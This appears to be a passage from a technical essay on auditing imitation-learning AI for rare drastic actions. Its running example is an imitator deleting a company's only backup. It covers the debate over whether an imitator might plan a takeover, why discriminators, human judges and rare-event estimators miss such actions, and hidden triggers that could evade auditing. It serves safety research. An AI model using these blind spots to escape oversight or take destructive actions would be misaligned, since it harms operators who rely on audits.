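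Rhodes, Xu and Gutmann (2020), in *Telescoping Density-Ratio Estimation*, found that ratio estimates are often badly wrong once the KL divergence between two distributions exceeds about 20 nats. A classifier can then separate the samples almost perfectly but estimate the ratio poorly. In their simplest example, the classifier had one number to learn and 10,000 samples from each distribution, yet it ended far from the right answer. Increasing the sample size exponentially reduced the error only linearly. A good imitator diverges from people by much less than 20 nats on a single decision, but the divergence adds up over a session. At the 0.05 nats per word that Jumelet and Zuidema measured, it reaches 20 nats after 400 words.

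Rhodes and colleagues proposed building a chain of intermediate data sets between the two samples, estimating the ratio between each set and the next, and multiplying the results, which greatly improved their estimates. *Estimating the Density Ratio between Distributions with High Discrepancy* (2023) criticizes this method because each classifier is trained on one pair of data sets but applied to points from outside that pair. A newer estimator in *Flow-Based Density Ratio Estimation for Intractable Distributions with Applications in Genomics* (2026) may also struggle when the two distributions don't overlap. The paper suggests plotting the estimated log ratios for both samples and treating a lack of overlap between the plots as a warning. The chain can't solve the problem with the backups, because the human record at one end of it has no deletions.

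### Would a capable discriminator recognize a drastic action?

A discriminator with a good enough model of human behavior might not need examples of people deleting backups. People don't need a record of a million decisions to guess that an administrator won't destroy the company's data on purpose. Some researchers have used a similar idea to argue that imitation is safe.

The argument is a reply to a worry that Krueger (2019) raised in *Imitation learning considered unsafe?* People plan, so a flexible model trained to copy their decisions should learn something like their planning process, though probably not an exact copy of it. For example, a person may plan only so far ahead, while the imitator learns to plan without that limit. That imitator might pursue dangerous goals. Krueger was very uncertain how much this matters, and said that mistakes in imitation may be relatively harmless.

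In the discussion that followed, the case for safety started with an imitator that no discriminator of a certain capability can distinguish from the human. Suppose the human could violently take control of an AI laboratory but never does. If the imitator tried to, even a fairly simple discriminator could identify the attempt as something the human wouldn't do. A subtler plan might escape a discriminator given only the imitator's actions, but one with access to its internal states might detect the plan. Detecting the plan should be no harder than devising it, so a discriminator at least as capable as the imitator should succeed. The case still needs an argument that the discriminator's judgment generalizes to new situations.

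Krueger replied that he didn't expect imitators this close to perfect to be available on a deadline, and that he was worried about the ones people would build in the coming decades. He also thought that a preference for simple models would favor a planner over something like a lookup table of human behavior. In a later exchange he described how a neural network might discover planning in general before it learned the limits that people put on it, and could be dangerous in between.

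Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, take the optimistic side, arguing that an imitator that took control of humanity and then allowed human extinction would be "easily distinguishable" from a human, since no human has ever taken such control. They doubt that an imitator would mistake human planning for optimal planning, because even very careful human work looks nothing like taking over the world to guarantee a result. They also argue that a model that copies people in most contexts and plans optimally in a few would be needlessly complicated. They expect an advanced learning algorithm to make any small change to the model that would explain the data better.

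This is a good argument against frequent drastic actions, but a weaker one against rare ones. Training does little to remove a spurious probability of 10^-6, because the penalty for it is so small. Cohen and Hutter also contributed to Cohen and colleagues' theorem about unprecedented events, which shows that even an ideal imitator assigns a little probability to behavior no person would consider. The two papers are compatible, because that probability matters mainly when an agent optimizes against the imitator rather than sampling from it.

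Others dispute what the human record shows. When Grilo (2024) posted a preprint of *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* for discussion, Matthew Barnett agreed with its conclusion but objected that nobody has taken control of humanity because nobody has been able to, so we have no data on what people would do with that much power. He would be surprised if fewer than 10 percent of people would take ten trillion dollars without broad consent if they could. Grilo thought that very few would, and that a good imitator would share people's limited desire for power. They disagree about h(a|x) in a context x that has never occurred, so a discriminator trained on the record has no examples of it. Geoffrey Miller raised a separate problem, that some people do want most or all of humanity to die. A faithful imitator of those people would be dangerous, and a discriminator would not flag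 it.

### Recognizing an action and finding it in advance

An auditor may not find a drastic action before deployment, even if a discriminator would recognize it immediately. In the running example, the best discriminator would correctly give odds of 1,000 to 1 that a deletion of the only backup came from the imitator and not a person. But a million samples from the imitator have a 37 percent chance of containing no such deletion. If the imitator wipes disks only after the company's first court order, samples from ordinary contexts will never show this behavior.

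*Generative adversarial networks*, which train an imitator and a discriminator against each other, have the same limitation. The discriminator can penalize only actions that the imitator produces during training, and the imitator would produce the rare action about once in a million decisions.

If the discriminator can recognize the action before it takes effect, the company can use it as a filter. The company could block a flagged deletion and ask an administrator to decide, without having measured how likely the deletion was. The filter helps only if it rarely flags ordinary work. It is less reliable when an agent optimizes against the imitator, because the agent may find harmful actions that the discriminator fails to flag.

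Access to internal states might help an auditor find problems earlier. If the imitator prepares to delete a backup in one decision out of a thousand but carries it out in one out of a million, the preparations are much easier to catch in a sample than the deletions. However, the record contains only what administrators did, not how often they considered deleting a backup and decided against it, so the auditor can't tell whether the imitator considers it more often than people do.

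A discriminator accurate enough to certify the tail would already contain the human distribution. Rearranging the formula for the ratio gives

h(a) = m(a) × D(a)/[1 − D(a)]

Anyone who knew both m and D exactly could calculate h for every action the imitator might take. A discriminator trained on the same record as the imitator therefore has to predict what people do in cases the record doesn't cover, just as the imitator does.

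## Can human judges spot actions no person would take?

An experienced administrator knows things about administrators that aren't in the company's record. She has worked elsewhere, heard about other people's disasters, and knows what would get her fired. If an imitator wipes every disk after the company's first court order, she can call this absurd even though she has never dealt with such an order and the record contains none. An auditor who uses a human judge might therefore not have to wait for examples of what people do in that situation.

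### A blind comparison

Suppose the auditor wants to know how many of the imitator's new actions are spurious. She could proceed as follows:

1. Sample actions from the imitator and keep those that are absent from the record, each with its context.
2. Mix in rare actions that people really took.
3. Put everything in the same format and shuffle it.
4. Ask judges to flag each action that no administrator would take in that context, without telling them where it came from.

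For the human actions, she can use the 20,000 that occur exactly once in the record.

Let α be the share of genuine actions that judges flag, s the share of spurious ones they catch, and π the spurious share of the imitator's new actions. Judges then flag a share F of those actions, where

F = sπ + α(1 − π), so π = (F − α)/(s − α)

The researcher can use the human actions to estimate α, the share of human actions that judges flag. She can't use them to estimate s, the share of spurious actions that judges flag, because none of them is spurious. Since s is at most one, the share of the imitator's actions that are spurious, π, is at least (F − α)/(1 − α), where F is the share of the imitator's actions that judges flag. If judges flag 5 percent of the human actions and 8 percent of the imitator's, at least about 3.2 percent of the imitator's are spurious. If judges catch only half of the spurious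 ones, the share is about 6.7 percent. She can estimate s by planting spurious actions of her own, though judges may spot these more easily than the imitator's mistakes.

The formula also assumes that judges flag the imitator's genuine actions as often as they flag human actions. This assumption fails if judges can recognize the imitator by its wording.

### Evidence from Turing tests

Most of the evidence on human judges comes from Turing tests, in which a judge tries to tell a person from a machine. In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2026) had judges compare a person with an AI system in short text chats. Three systems passed for the person at least half the time when suitably prompted. According to UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, judges chose GPT-4.5 over the real person 73 percent of the time when its prompt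 gave it a persona. Judges who are wrong that often have noticed a difference between GPT-4.5 and the person but misread it, so this result isn't evidence that GPT-4.5 behaves as people do.

Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, expected Finnish judges to detect ChatGPT 5.2 because its training data probably contain little everyday Finnish. But after 36 games, 17 judges were right, 16 were wrong and three were undecided. Judges did worst when they relied on language, most often by treating slang as a sign of a human author. In those rounds, wrong answers exceeded right ones by 35 percentage points. When judges looked for known limitations of language models, right answers exceeded wrong ones by 29 percentage points.

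A judge may do no better than chance because the two sources are alike or because the judge misses a real difference. Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond pass or fail*, separated these explanations with 3,824 human judges, who compared written answers to questions about short stories. When asked to pick out the AI's answer, the judges had a sensitivity (d', which is zero at chance) of 1.36 for GPT-4 and 0.77 for GPT-5. When asked to pick out the human answer instead, they had a sensitivity of 1.10 against GPT-4 and 0.27 against GPT-5. Yet a simple statistical model using 12 features, such as typos and punctuation, told GPT-5's answers from human ones with 92.5 percent accuracy. GPT-5 was also a better judge than people, with a sensitivity of about 2, though its explanations only partly matched the features that predicted its choices.

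Some people are much better judges than others. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust*, paid readers to label 300 articles as written by a human or a machine. Half were machine-written. On the first 60, four readers with little experience of language models flagged 57 percent of the machine articles and about 52 percent of the human ones as machine-written, and were confident in their answers. Five readers who often used the models for writing flagged 93 percent of the machine articles and 4 percent of the human ones. Over all 300 articles, the majority vote of these five made only one error, which was to miss a machine article.

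These experts were good at recognizing machine prose, partly from words that the models overuse. But an imitator can write such prose while doing what an administrator would do, or make an absurd decision in a human style. An auditor should therefore remove stylistic cues where possible and choose judges who know the administrator's work.

### Judging movement instead of text

In *Navigation Turing Test (NTT)*, Devlin, Georgescu and colleagues (2021) showed sixty judges pairs of videos in which a game character walked to a target, and asked which video was more likely to show a human player. In two studies with different trained agents, the judges were right 84 and 77 percent of the time, and the majority vote was right on every pair that showed one human and one agent.

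Milani, Juliani and colleagues (2023) repeated the comparisons in *Navigates Like Me* and found a median accuracy of 83 percent for both agents. They then trained a new agent with penalties for swinging the camera, hitting walls and moving too slowly, and gave it finer control over turns. Accuracy dropped to 50 percent, even though the new agent hadn't learned from human recordings. Correcting a few visible faults was enough to pass the test, so passing is weak evidence that an agent matches the human distribution of actions.

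This test provides even less evidence about rare actions. Each of the 92 judges of the new agent saw the same six pairs of videos. Even if the agent behaved flawlessly in all six of its videos, it could still do something bizarre in up to 39 percent of its runs, at 95 percent confidence. Having more judges watch the same videos wouldn't lower this limit, because it wouldn't add any runs.

*Learning Human-Like RL Agents Through Trajectory Optimization With Action Quantization* (2025) reports a more recent ranking of trained agents and people, which also concerned how behavior usually looks. Judges preferred the human videos in 74 percent of the comparisons that included them, and the best agent's videos in 71 percent. Plain imitation of the human demonstrations reached only 43 percent.

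### Why most flags are false

Suppose one in 10,000 of the imitator's actions is spurious, and judges catch every spurious action but also flag 1 percent of genuine ones. In a million actions, they would flag all 100 spurious ones and 9,999 of the 999,900 genuine ones. Only 100 of the 10,099 flags, just under 1 percent, would be correct.

The auditor can do better by showing judges only new actions. These include all the spurious actions, so if they make up 2.5 percent of the imitator's output, 0.4 percent of them are spurious. The table's figures are still calculated as if judges catch every spurious action.

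| Actions shown to judges | Genuine actions flagged | Flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| All | 1% | 1% |
| All | 0.01% | 50% |
| New only | 1% | 29% |
| New only | 5% | 7% |
| New only | 33% | 1.2% |

The last row is plausible. In *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (2025), judges who talked to one partner for five minutes accepted real people as human only 67 percent of the time. They accepted GPT-4 54 percent of the time and ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, 22 percent. In a test with recorded speech, *Human or Machine?* (2026), judges recognized about 70 percent of the real human dialogues. An administrator judging familiar work should do better, but she will find unusual actions harder to judge than typical ones.

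It is also expensive to prove that a false-flag rate is low. The five expert readers flagged none of 150 human articles, which by the rule of three puts their joint false-flag rate below 2 percent. To show that the rate is below 0.01 percent, the auditor would need 30,000 human examples with no false flags. At the $2 per article that Russell and colleagues paid each reader, having five readers judge all 30,000 would cost $300,000.

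The blind comparison needs much less, because it uses only the difference between two flag rates, so the auditor doesn't have to know which flags are correct. With judges who flag 1 percent of genuine actions, she would need about 17 million actions from each source to detect a spurious share of 10^-4 with 90 percent power. If she uses only new actions, about 13,000 from each source are enough, and the record has 20,000. She also doesn't have to name a class in advance, which is an advantage over the statistical tests. But the comparison depends on judges flagging genuine actions from both sources at the same rate. If a quirk of the imitator raises the false-flag rate on its actions from 1 to 1.4 percent, the result will look the same as a spurious share of 10^-4.

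### Missing what rarely appears

Judges also miss more targets when targets are rare. When Wolfe and colleagues reduced the share of images containing a target from 50 percent to 1 percent, the share of targets that people missed rose from 7 to 30 percent, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Professionals also miss rare targets, and *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites miss rates as high as 30 percent for radiologists and 95 percent for baggage screeners. These are all visual searches, but reading thousands of ordinary commands to find an absurd one seems similar enough to worry about. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) attributes the misses to lapses of attention, which would affect readers too.

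In the Finnish test and the studies by Jones and Bergen, Zhao and colleagues, and Russell and colleagues, half the material came from machines. An auditor can't assume the same miss rates if only one in several hundred of the actions her judges see is spurious. She has to measure s with spurious actions that are about as rare. For example, she could hide 50 invented actions among the 26,000 real and imitated ones. If judges missed 15 of them, she would know the miss rate to within about 13 percentage points.

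Planting more targets may not be enough to keep the judges alert. Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies, including having people search in pairs and making them respond more slowly. Only inserting bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped, and it also increased false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting extra test cases was no more sensitive than having two people screen each case. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* also describes the low-prevalence effect as stubborn.

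### Strange but genuine, ordinary but wrong

A judge asked what an administrator would do will probably imagine one who is alert and trying to do the job. Real records also contain commands typed into the wrong window, jokes between colleagues, and random letters entered by a cat walking across the keyboard. A judge may therefore say that no administrator would enter forty random letters, even though the record contains a case of it. The rate at which judges flag human actions that appear only once in the records shows how often they make this mistake.

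Other errors look normal. A judge will let an invented approval number pass unless she checks whether the approval exists. If she sees a command to wipe a disk but not the ticket that prompted it, she can't tell whether the server was due for retirement. Giving her the whole context helps, but it slows each judgment, and she may still overlook the one line in yesterday's email that matters.

Judges also disagree with one another. Four of the five experts nearly always recognized articles by a new model, but the fifth caught only 17 percent of them, and none once the model had tried to make its articles sound human. Another expert flagged 30 percent of the human articles in one batch as machine-written. When Devlin and colleagues' judges compared the same two types of agent in two studies, they preferred one of them 78 percent of the time in the first and 62 percent in the second. The researchers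 had matched the videos of these agents, and suspected that the difference came from the other videos the judges saw.

A majority vote removes errors that only one judge makes, but not errors that most of the judges share. If five judges each flagged 4 percent of genuine actions independently, the majority would flag only 0.06 percent. However, their errors are not independent, because a genuine action that looks bizarre to one judge will often look bizarre to all five. Voting is also a poor way to decide whether people ever do something. A judge who once watched an administrator wipe a live server knows that it happens, even if the other four have never seen it.

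### From plausibility to probability

Judges might also help estimate h, which the best possible discriminator would compare with m. In *Unifying Human and Statistical Evaluation for Natural Language Generation*, Hashimoto, Zhang and Liang (2019) calculated m from the model and used human ratings in place of h. Twenty online workers rated how typical each sentence was, and their average rating had a correlation of 0.92 with the log of the sentence's frequency on Reddit. A classifier then used each sentence's rating and its probability under the model to guess whether a person or the model wrote it. Their score, HUSE, is twice the classifier's error rate, so it is 1 when the two sources are indistinguishable and 0 when the classifier is always right.

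Combining judges' ratings with the model's probabilities exposed a fault that the ratings alone missed. When Hashimoto and colleagues lowered the temperature of a headline-writing model from 1 to 0.7, the score based on ratings alone rose from 0.58 to 0.92, so the headlines looked almost human. HUSE fell from 0.53 to 0.26, because the model had nearly stopped writing many kinds of headline that people write. The same combination could in principle reveal overestimation, when the imitator gives a high probability to an action that judges find strange. Hashimoto and colleagues point out that a low HUSE shows that a model is bad, but a high one can't prove that it is good. They also collected ratings for only 100 sentences from each model, and a sample of that size has about a 1 percent chance of including an error that occurs once in 10,000 sentences.

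The ratings are too coarse to distinguish between very rare actions. The two lowest valid ratings were "Specific" and "Rare", with "Invalid" below them. Deleting the only backup would count as "Rare" whether people do it once in a million decisions or once in a billion. The high correlation doesn't show that judges can tell such rates apart, since it covers only sentences common enough for someone to count.

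A finer scale wouldn't solve this, because judges lack the experience to use it. An administrator who makes 20 decisions a day for 30 years makes about 150,000 in her career. If she has never deleted the only backup, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 2 × 10^-5 on her own rate, which is 20,000 times the human rate in the running example. She has also heard stories about colleagues and other companies, but she doesn't know how many uneventful decisions were made for each incident. She can say with confidence that administrators sometimes delete the only backup, but she would judge an imitator that does so at the human rate of 10^-9 the same as one that does so at 10^-6.

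## How accurately can the imitator's own tail be measured?

A computer can distinguish an imitator's rate of 10^-6 from one of 10^-9, which a human judge can't do. The auditor can run the imitator as many times as her computing resources allow, so how well she knows m is limited mainly by computation. Her knowledge of h depends on what people have already done.

The simplest method is direct sampling, in which she lets the imitator make decisions and counts how often it deletes the only backup. A count of N typically fluctuates by about √N, so measuring m to within about 10 percent takes about 100 deletions, or 10^8 decisions when m is 10^-6. The table assumes 1,000 copies of the imitator, each making ten decisions a second, and compares them with the company's 200 administrators.

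| Probability | Decisions for 10% error | Imitator | Administrators |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^-3 | 10^5 | 10 seconds | 5 weeks |
| 10^-6 | 10^8 | 3 hours | 100 years |
| 10^-9 | 10^11 | 4 months | 100,000 years |

If the imitator takes a minute to compute each decision, sampling takes 600 times longer, and the three hours become about ten weeks. She therefore has a reason to look for a faster method than direct sampling.

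The rate also mixes two kinds of chance. One is which context comes up, and the other is which action the imitator samples in that context. If P(x) is the probability of context x and S is the harmful class, then

m(S) = Σ P(x) m(S|x), summed over all contexts x

A deletion rate of 10^-6 could mean that every context carries a one-in-a-million risk, or that one context in a million always leads to a deletion. In the first case, the recorded contexts are enough, and more computation improves the estimate. In the second, a record of a million contexts has a 37 percent chance of including no dangerous context, and running the imitator on that record would then never produce a deletion, however many times it was repeated.

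### Importance sampling

The auditor can calculate the probability of one exact command, but there are too many ways to delete a backup to list them all, so she has to estimate their total probability by sampling. *Importance sampling* reduces the number of samples she needs. She alters the imitator so that it deletes backups often, samples from the altered version, and corrects the estimate for the alteration.

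Let q(a) be the probability of action a under the altered version, called the *proposal*. Multiplying and dividing by q gives

m(S) = Σ m(a) = Σ q(a) × [m(a)/q(a)], summed over the actions in S

She estimates the last sum by averaging over samples from q, giving each sampled action in S the weight m(a)/q(a) and every other action zero. This estimate is right on average as long as q can produce every action in S that the imitator can.

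Suppose that in some context the imitator deletes the backup with command A with probability 9 × 10^-7, and with command B with probability 10^-7, for a total of 10^-6. The proposal uses A 30 percent of the time and B 20 percent. The weights are then

- 9 × 10^-7/0.3 = 3 × 10^-6 for A
- 10^-7/0.2 = 5 × 10^-7 for B

If 100 samples include 33 of A and 18 of B, the estimate is (33 × 3 × 10^-6 + 18 × 5 × 10^-7)/100 = 1.08 × 10^-6. With this proposal, about 175 samples give a typical error of 10 percent, whereas direct sampling needs 10^8 for the same error.

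The ideal proposal would sample only actions in S, in proportion to the imitator's probabilities. Every weight would then equal m(S), so a single sample would give the exact answer. *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (Beh, Flayac and colleagues, 2026) calls this the zero-variance distribution. The tester would need to know m(S) to write it down, so in practice she looks for a proposal close to it.

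### When the proposal misses part of the event

Suppose the auditor alters the imitator in a way that favors the wrong command, so that it uses B half the time and A only once in 100,000 samples. In 1,000 samples she will probably see about 500 uses of B and none of A. Each use of B has a weight of 2 × 10^-7, so her estimate is 10^-7, a tenth of the true value. The weights she sees vary so little that she would report a standard error of about 3 percent.

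The estimate is still right on average. About one run in 100 includes an A, whose weight is 0.09, and that run's estimate is about 90 times too high. The other 99 estimates are too low, and there is no way to tell from their samples. If the proposal never produced A, every estimate would be too low.

*Logarithmic Accuracy in Importance Sampling via Large Deviations* (Choi and Glynn, 2025) analyzes this failure in general. With a poor proposal and too few samples, importance sampling in effect estimates the probability of a smaller event inside the one of interest. Choi and Glynn warn that the sample variance can look fine even when the estimate is far too low.

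Chatterjee and Diaconis worked out how many samples are enough. According to their result, which Beh and colleagues restate, the number is about

e^KL(m given S, q)

where "m given S" is the distribution of the imitator's harmful actions alone, here 90 percent A and 10 percent B. For direct sampling, q is m itself and the formula gives 1/m(S), or a million. It gives between two and three for the good proposal and about 24,000 for the bad one. (These numbers are where the estimate starts to be usable, and a 10 percent error takes more.)

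Beh and colleagues sharpen the result by looking at the individual ratios as well as their average logarithm. If a harmful action makes up a substantial share of the event, the number of samples has to be much larger than that action's ratio. For A under the bad proposal, the ratio is 0.9/10^-5 = 90,000, so 24,000 samples would usually still miss A.

The auditor can't calculate either number without knowing how the imitator deletes backups. She can compare the estimates from several different proposals, and if they differ, at least one proposal has missed something. Agreement is weaker evidence, since all the proposals may have missed the same command.

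Long outputs make the problem worse because the KL divergence adds up over tokens. At 20 nats, the formula already gives almost 500 million samples.

### Multilevel splitting

*Multilevel splitting* breaks a small probability into a product of larger ones. The auditor needs a score for how close a run came to the harmful outcome, and a series of rising thresholds L₁ to L_K, the last of which is the outcome itself. Then

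P(score ≥ L_K) = P(score ≥ L₁) × P(score ≥ L₂ | score ≥ L₁) × … × P(score ≥ L_K | score ≥ L_(K−1))

Six factors of one tenth make 10^-6. To estimate them, she could proceed as follows:

1. Draw 1,000 random inputs, run the imitator on each and score the results.
2. Set the threshold so that the best 100 pass, and discard the rest.
3. Copy the survivors and make random changes to the copies. Reject any change that takes a copy below the threshold, and use a standard acceptance rule to keep the copies representative of all inputs above it.
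4. Repeat with the new set until enough runs reach the harmful outcome, then multiply the fractions that passed.

If the samples at each level were independent, the relative error after six levels would be √(6 × 9/1,000), or 23 percent. Reducing it to 10 percent would take 5,400 samples per level, or about 32,000 runs in total. The real error is larger because the copies resemble their originals.

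The method depends on the score rising gradually. If the imitator wipes disks whenever a ticket mentions a court order, a ticket about a lawyer's letter may still produce normal behavior and score no higher than a ticket about a printer. The scores would then not guide the search toward court orders.

### Experiments with random inputs

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) set up the standard test of such methods, which they called *low probability estimation*. They used small language models with one, two or four layers. The models always output their highest-scoring token, so all the randomness was in the inputs. Each input was a string of tokens drawn independently from one of eight distributions, such as English words or fragments of Python code. The rare event was the model outputting a particular token.

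The researchers chose tokens with probabilities between 10^-9 and 10^-5, measured by running each model on 2^32 (about 4.3 billion) inputs. Each estimation method could use only 2^16 (65,536) runs. Two methods used importance sampling, relying on the model's gradients to find input tokens that would raise the target token's score. The one that treated each input position separately worked better on smaller models, while the one that could also exploit combinations of tokens worked better on larger models.

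The other two methods extrapolated from the model's internal activations, so they didn't need to find an input that triggered the event. One split each internal state into two parts, treated the parts as independent, and combined every first part with every second part, which turned 65,536 real samples into 4.3 billion artificial ones. Importance sampling did best overall, followed by this recombination method. The simpler extrapolation method barely beat guessing a constant.

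Wu and Hilton remain interested in extrapolation because searching for an input sometimes can't work. Their example is a model that outputs a cryptographic hash of its input. Nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a given hash, but it is easy to estimate the probability of that hash by treating the output as random.

Many of the raw estimates in their comparison were zero, where their loss function is undefined, so they first fitted a curve from each method's estimates to the true probabilities. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, point out that nobody would know the true probabilities in a real deployment. They repeated the test with a loss that stays finite at zero and has an adjustable penalty for underestimates. They also added a form of multilevel splitting that searches over internal activations instead of inputs.

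The best method depended on how heavily the loss penalized underestimates. When it penalized them about as much as overestimates by the same factor, splitting performed best on the one-layer and four-layer models and tied with recombination on the two-layer model. When it penalized underestimates much more, recombination did better than splitting because it tends to overestimate. Wu and Hilton's loss penalizes underestimates more heavily in this way, assigning 6.7 to an estimate ten times too low and 1.4 to one ten times too high.

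An auditor should therefore choose a method based on how she will use the estimate. If she wants to limit the risk from a quantilizer, which depends on m/f, underestimating m is dangerous, so she might prefer recombination, which usually errs on the high side. If she wants to show that the imitator overestimates a class, an inflated m could lead her to reject a faithful imitator. Recombination also doesn't give her an upper limit on m. It errs high because it treats the two parts of an internal state as independent when they are only uncorrelated, and on another model the same assumption could make the estimate too low. Butler and Finelli's objection to assuming independent software failures applies here too.

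None of these methods is precise yet. In Parulekar and Liu's comparison, the standard deviation of the errors across tokens ranged from 0.6 to 3.1 powers of ten, and even 0.6 is a factor of four. The importance-sampling methods often returned zero for the rarest tokens. Splitting may err in the other direction by counting extreme internal states that no real text could produce. The "true" values are also uncertain, because a token with probability 10^-9 comes up only about four times in 4.3 billion runs, which leaves a relative error of about 48 percent.

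*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) applied splitting to much larger models and to whole responses. Its method, RareTrap, needs only the model's replies. It draws 200 random numbers, turns them into a 40-token prompt using the vocabulary of a small second model, and scores the reply for length or repetition. Splitting then changes the random numbers to find prompts that produce more extreme replies. The open models always chose the most probable token, so the randomness was again in the inputs. The two commercial models used their providers' ordinary random sampling, which added randomness in the outputs.

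Using 3,700 runs, RareTrap estimated a probability of 3.4 × 10^-4 that Claude Sonnet 4.6 would write a reply of at least 20,000 tokens. In the four cases where Eshra and colleagues compared RareTrap with direct sampling, the average of five RareTrap estimates fell within direct sampling's 95 percent interval. They make no claim about accuracy for much rarer events.

Eshra and colleagues also found that changing the second model, which generates the prompts, could change an estimate by up to a factor of about 100. Because the probability depends on the prompt distribution P(x) as well as on the model, they caution that their numbers don't estimate how often the behavior occurs in deployment. An auditor who wants to estimate that frequency needs a test in which each context is as common as it is at the company.

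### Experiments with random outputs

Testing only a model's most probable reply to each query ignores the randomness in how replies are sampled. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) estimated, for each query, the probability that a randomly sampled reply would be harmful. For one model, Llama-3.1-8B, the most probable reply was harmful for 1.6 percent of the 313 queries, but 74 percent of the queries produced at least one harmful reply when 10,000 replies were sampled for each.

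Their importance sampling uses an unsafe version of the model as the proposal. To create it, they compare the model's internal activations on safe and unsafe examples, then add the average difference to its activations as it generates text. To keep the importance weights from becoming extreme, they can mix the unsafe version's token probabilities with the original's, or use the unsafe version for only the first few tokens. With the second method, the weight depends only on those tokens, which avoids the 500 million samples that a long output might otherwise require. But this helps only if the opening of a reply affects whether the rest is harmful. If an imitator starts a session normally and makes an error an hour later, changing the opening may not make that error more common.

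The method matched direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and could estimate probabilities around 10^-4 from 500 samples. Some of its estimates were far lower, down to 5 × 10^-12, but the researchers had only 10,000 direct samples per query to check them against. They also excluded from the comparison any query for which direct sampling found nothing harmful. The agreement therefore supports the method down to about 10^-4, but doesn't test whether it misses part of an event whose probability is 10^-6.

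An automatic judge decided which replies were harmful, and its false positives limit how low the estimates can go. If a judge wrongly flags one harmless reply in 10,000, the estimated probability will be around 10^-4 even for a model that is never harmful. An auditor of backup deletions has an easier task, because she can run each command on a copy of the system and check whether the backup is gone.

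Angell and colleagues found that rewording a query could change the probability of a harmful reply by several orders of magnitude. An accurate m(S|x) for one context is therefore a poor estimate for another, so the auditor has to repeat the measurement over many contexts. They used extreme value theory to predict the worst case among queries they hadn't tested, and a later section applies the same theory to human behavior.

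### Staging rare situations for people

The human rate has the same two parts as the imitator's:

h(S) = Σ P(x) h(S|x)

The auditor can use importance sampling on situations, but not on people's choices. If she stages situation x with frequency q(x) and records what people do, the weight is P(x)/q(x), which doesn't depend on human choice probabilities. If she instead pressured administrators into deleting backups more often, she would have to weight each deletion by h/q to correct for the pressure, and h is what she is trying to find.

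How much this helps depends on why the action is rare. Suppose people delete the only backup only when an attempt to restore data fails and the disk is full. The table shows two ways this could produce a rate of 10^-9. The last column gives the number of drills needed to see about 100 deletions, enough for an error of 10 percent.

| How often the situation occurs | How often people then delete the backup | Drills needed |
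|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 million decisions | 1 in 10 | 1,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 decisions | 1 in 10,000 | 1 million |

Without staging the situation in drills, both cases would take 10^11 decisions. A thousand drills are feasible, but a million would use up every decision the administrators make in a year. Reweighting corrects for how rarely the situation occurs, but it doesn't make people's rare choices within that situation any more frequent.

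If the imitator also deletes backups only in this situation, she doesn't need to know how often the situation occurs to find the overestimation ratio, because P(x) appears in both m and h and cancels, leaving m(S|x)/h(S|x). If several situations can lead to a deletion, she needs to know their relative frequencies. She also has to think of them all, since a situation she never stages is like command A under the bad proposal.

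Driving simulators suit this method because a researcher can make the car ahead brake suddenly as often as she likes without anyone getting hurt. But a volunteer who can't be hurt may take more risks than on a real road, and after the third emergency in ten minutes he may drive more carefully. Similarly, an administrator who suspects a drill may check for a second backup that she would have forgotten about on an ordinary night. Reweighting can't correct for these changes in behavior, because it assumes that people act in the staged situation as they would in the real one.

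### A driver model in place of people

Replacing the people with a model of them makes the test much faster. In *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment*, Feng, Yan and colleagues (2021) wanted to know how often a self-driving car would crash on a highway full of human drivers. They simulated the human drivers with a model based on recordings of real traffic in Michigan. Every second, each simulated driver chooses one of 33 maneuvers: a lane change to either side or one of 31 levels of acceleration or braking. The probability of each maneuver is its frequency in similar recorded situations.

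Most of the simulated drivers always follow these frequencies. At critical moments, the driver most likely to cause a crash chooses from a proposal that favors dangerous maneuvers, and each changed choice gets the usual weight. Feng and colleagues changed less than 2 percent of the maneuvers near the self-driving car, which keeps the weights from multiplying over a whole drive. For one of the two cars they tested, 4.6 percent of the 400-meter test drives ended in a crash, compared with about one in several million under the recorded frequencies. After weighting, the crash rates agreed within the precision of the test. The method needed about 6,000 times fewer drives for this car, and about 500 times fewer for the other.

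Here the weights do correct for rare choices as well as rare situations, because the researchers know every choice probability in their own driver model. But since the weights depend on those probabilities, the result is accurate only for that model. If no driver in the recordings made a certain maneuver in a given situation, the model assigns it a probability of zero and it never occurs in the test. Feng and colleagues had about 14,000 recorded lane changes. By the rule of three, a kind of lane change that never appears among them could still make up 0.02 percent of real lane changes, which may matter a lot when crashes happen once in several million drives. More simulation would not reveal the missing maneuvers, because the driver model is itself an imitator trained on a finite record.

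## What can be tested when each situation occurs once?

Suppose administrators wiped a disk in 100 of the million recorded decisions. Two explanations fit that count. The wipes could be *slips*, mistakes that any administrator has a 1 in 10,000 chance of making in every context. Or they could be responses to *triggers*, details that appear in one context in 10,000 and make every administrator wipe the disk, in which case nobody wipes a disk without one.

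A context is everything the administrator has seen, so no two contexts are the same. If the auditor also has no idea what the triggers look like, the record can't tell her which world she is in. Each new context has a 1 in 10,000 chance of leading to a wipe either way, so a particular sequence of n decisions with k wipes has the same probability in both worlds:

(10^-4)^k × (1 − 10^-4)^(n−k)

An imitator that wipes the disk with probability 10^-4 in every context matches people exactly in the world of slips. In the world of triggers, it wipes disks as often as people do, but no administrator would have wiped 99.99 percent of those disks. A quantilizer with f = 0.01 built on this imitator could wipe a disk in up to one decision in 100. If it used the true human distribution in the world of triggers instead, it would wipe a disk in at most one decision in 10,000, and only where people do.

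### Why assumption-free methods fail

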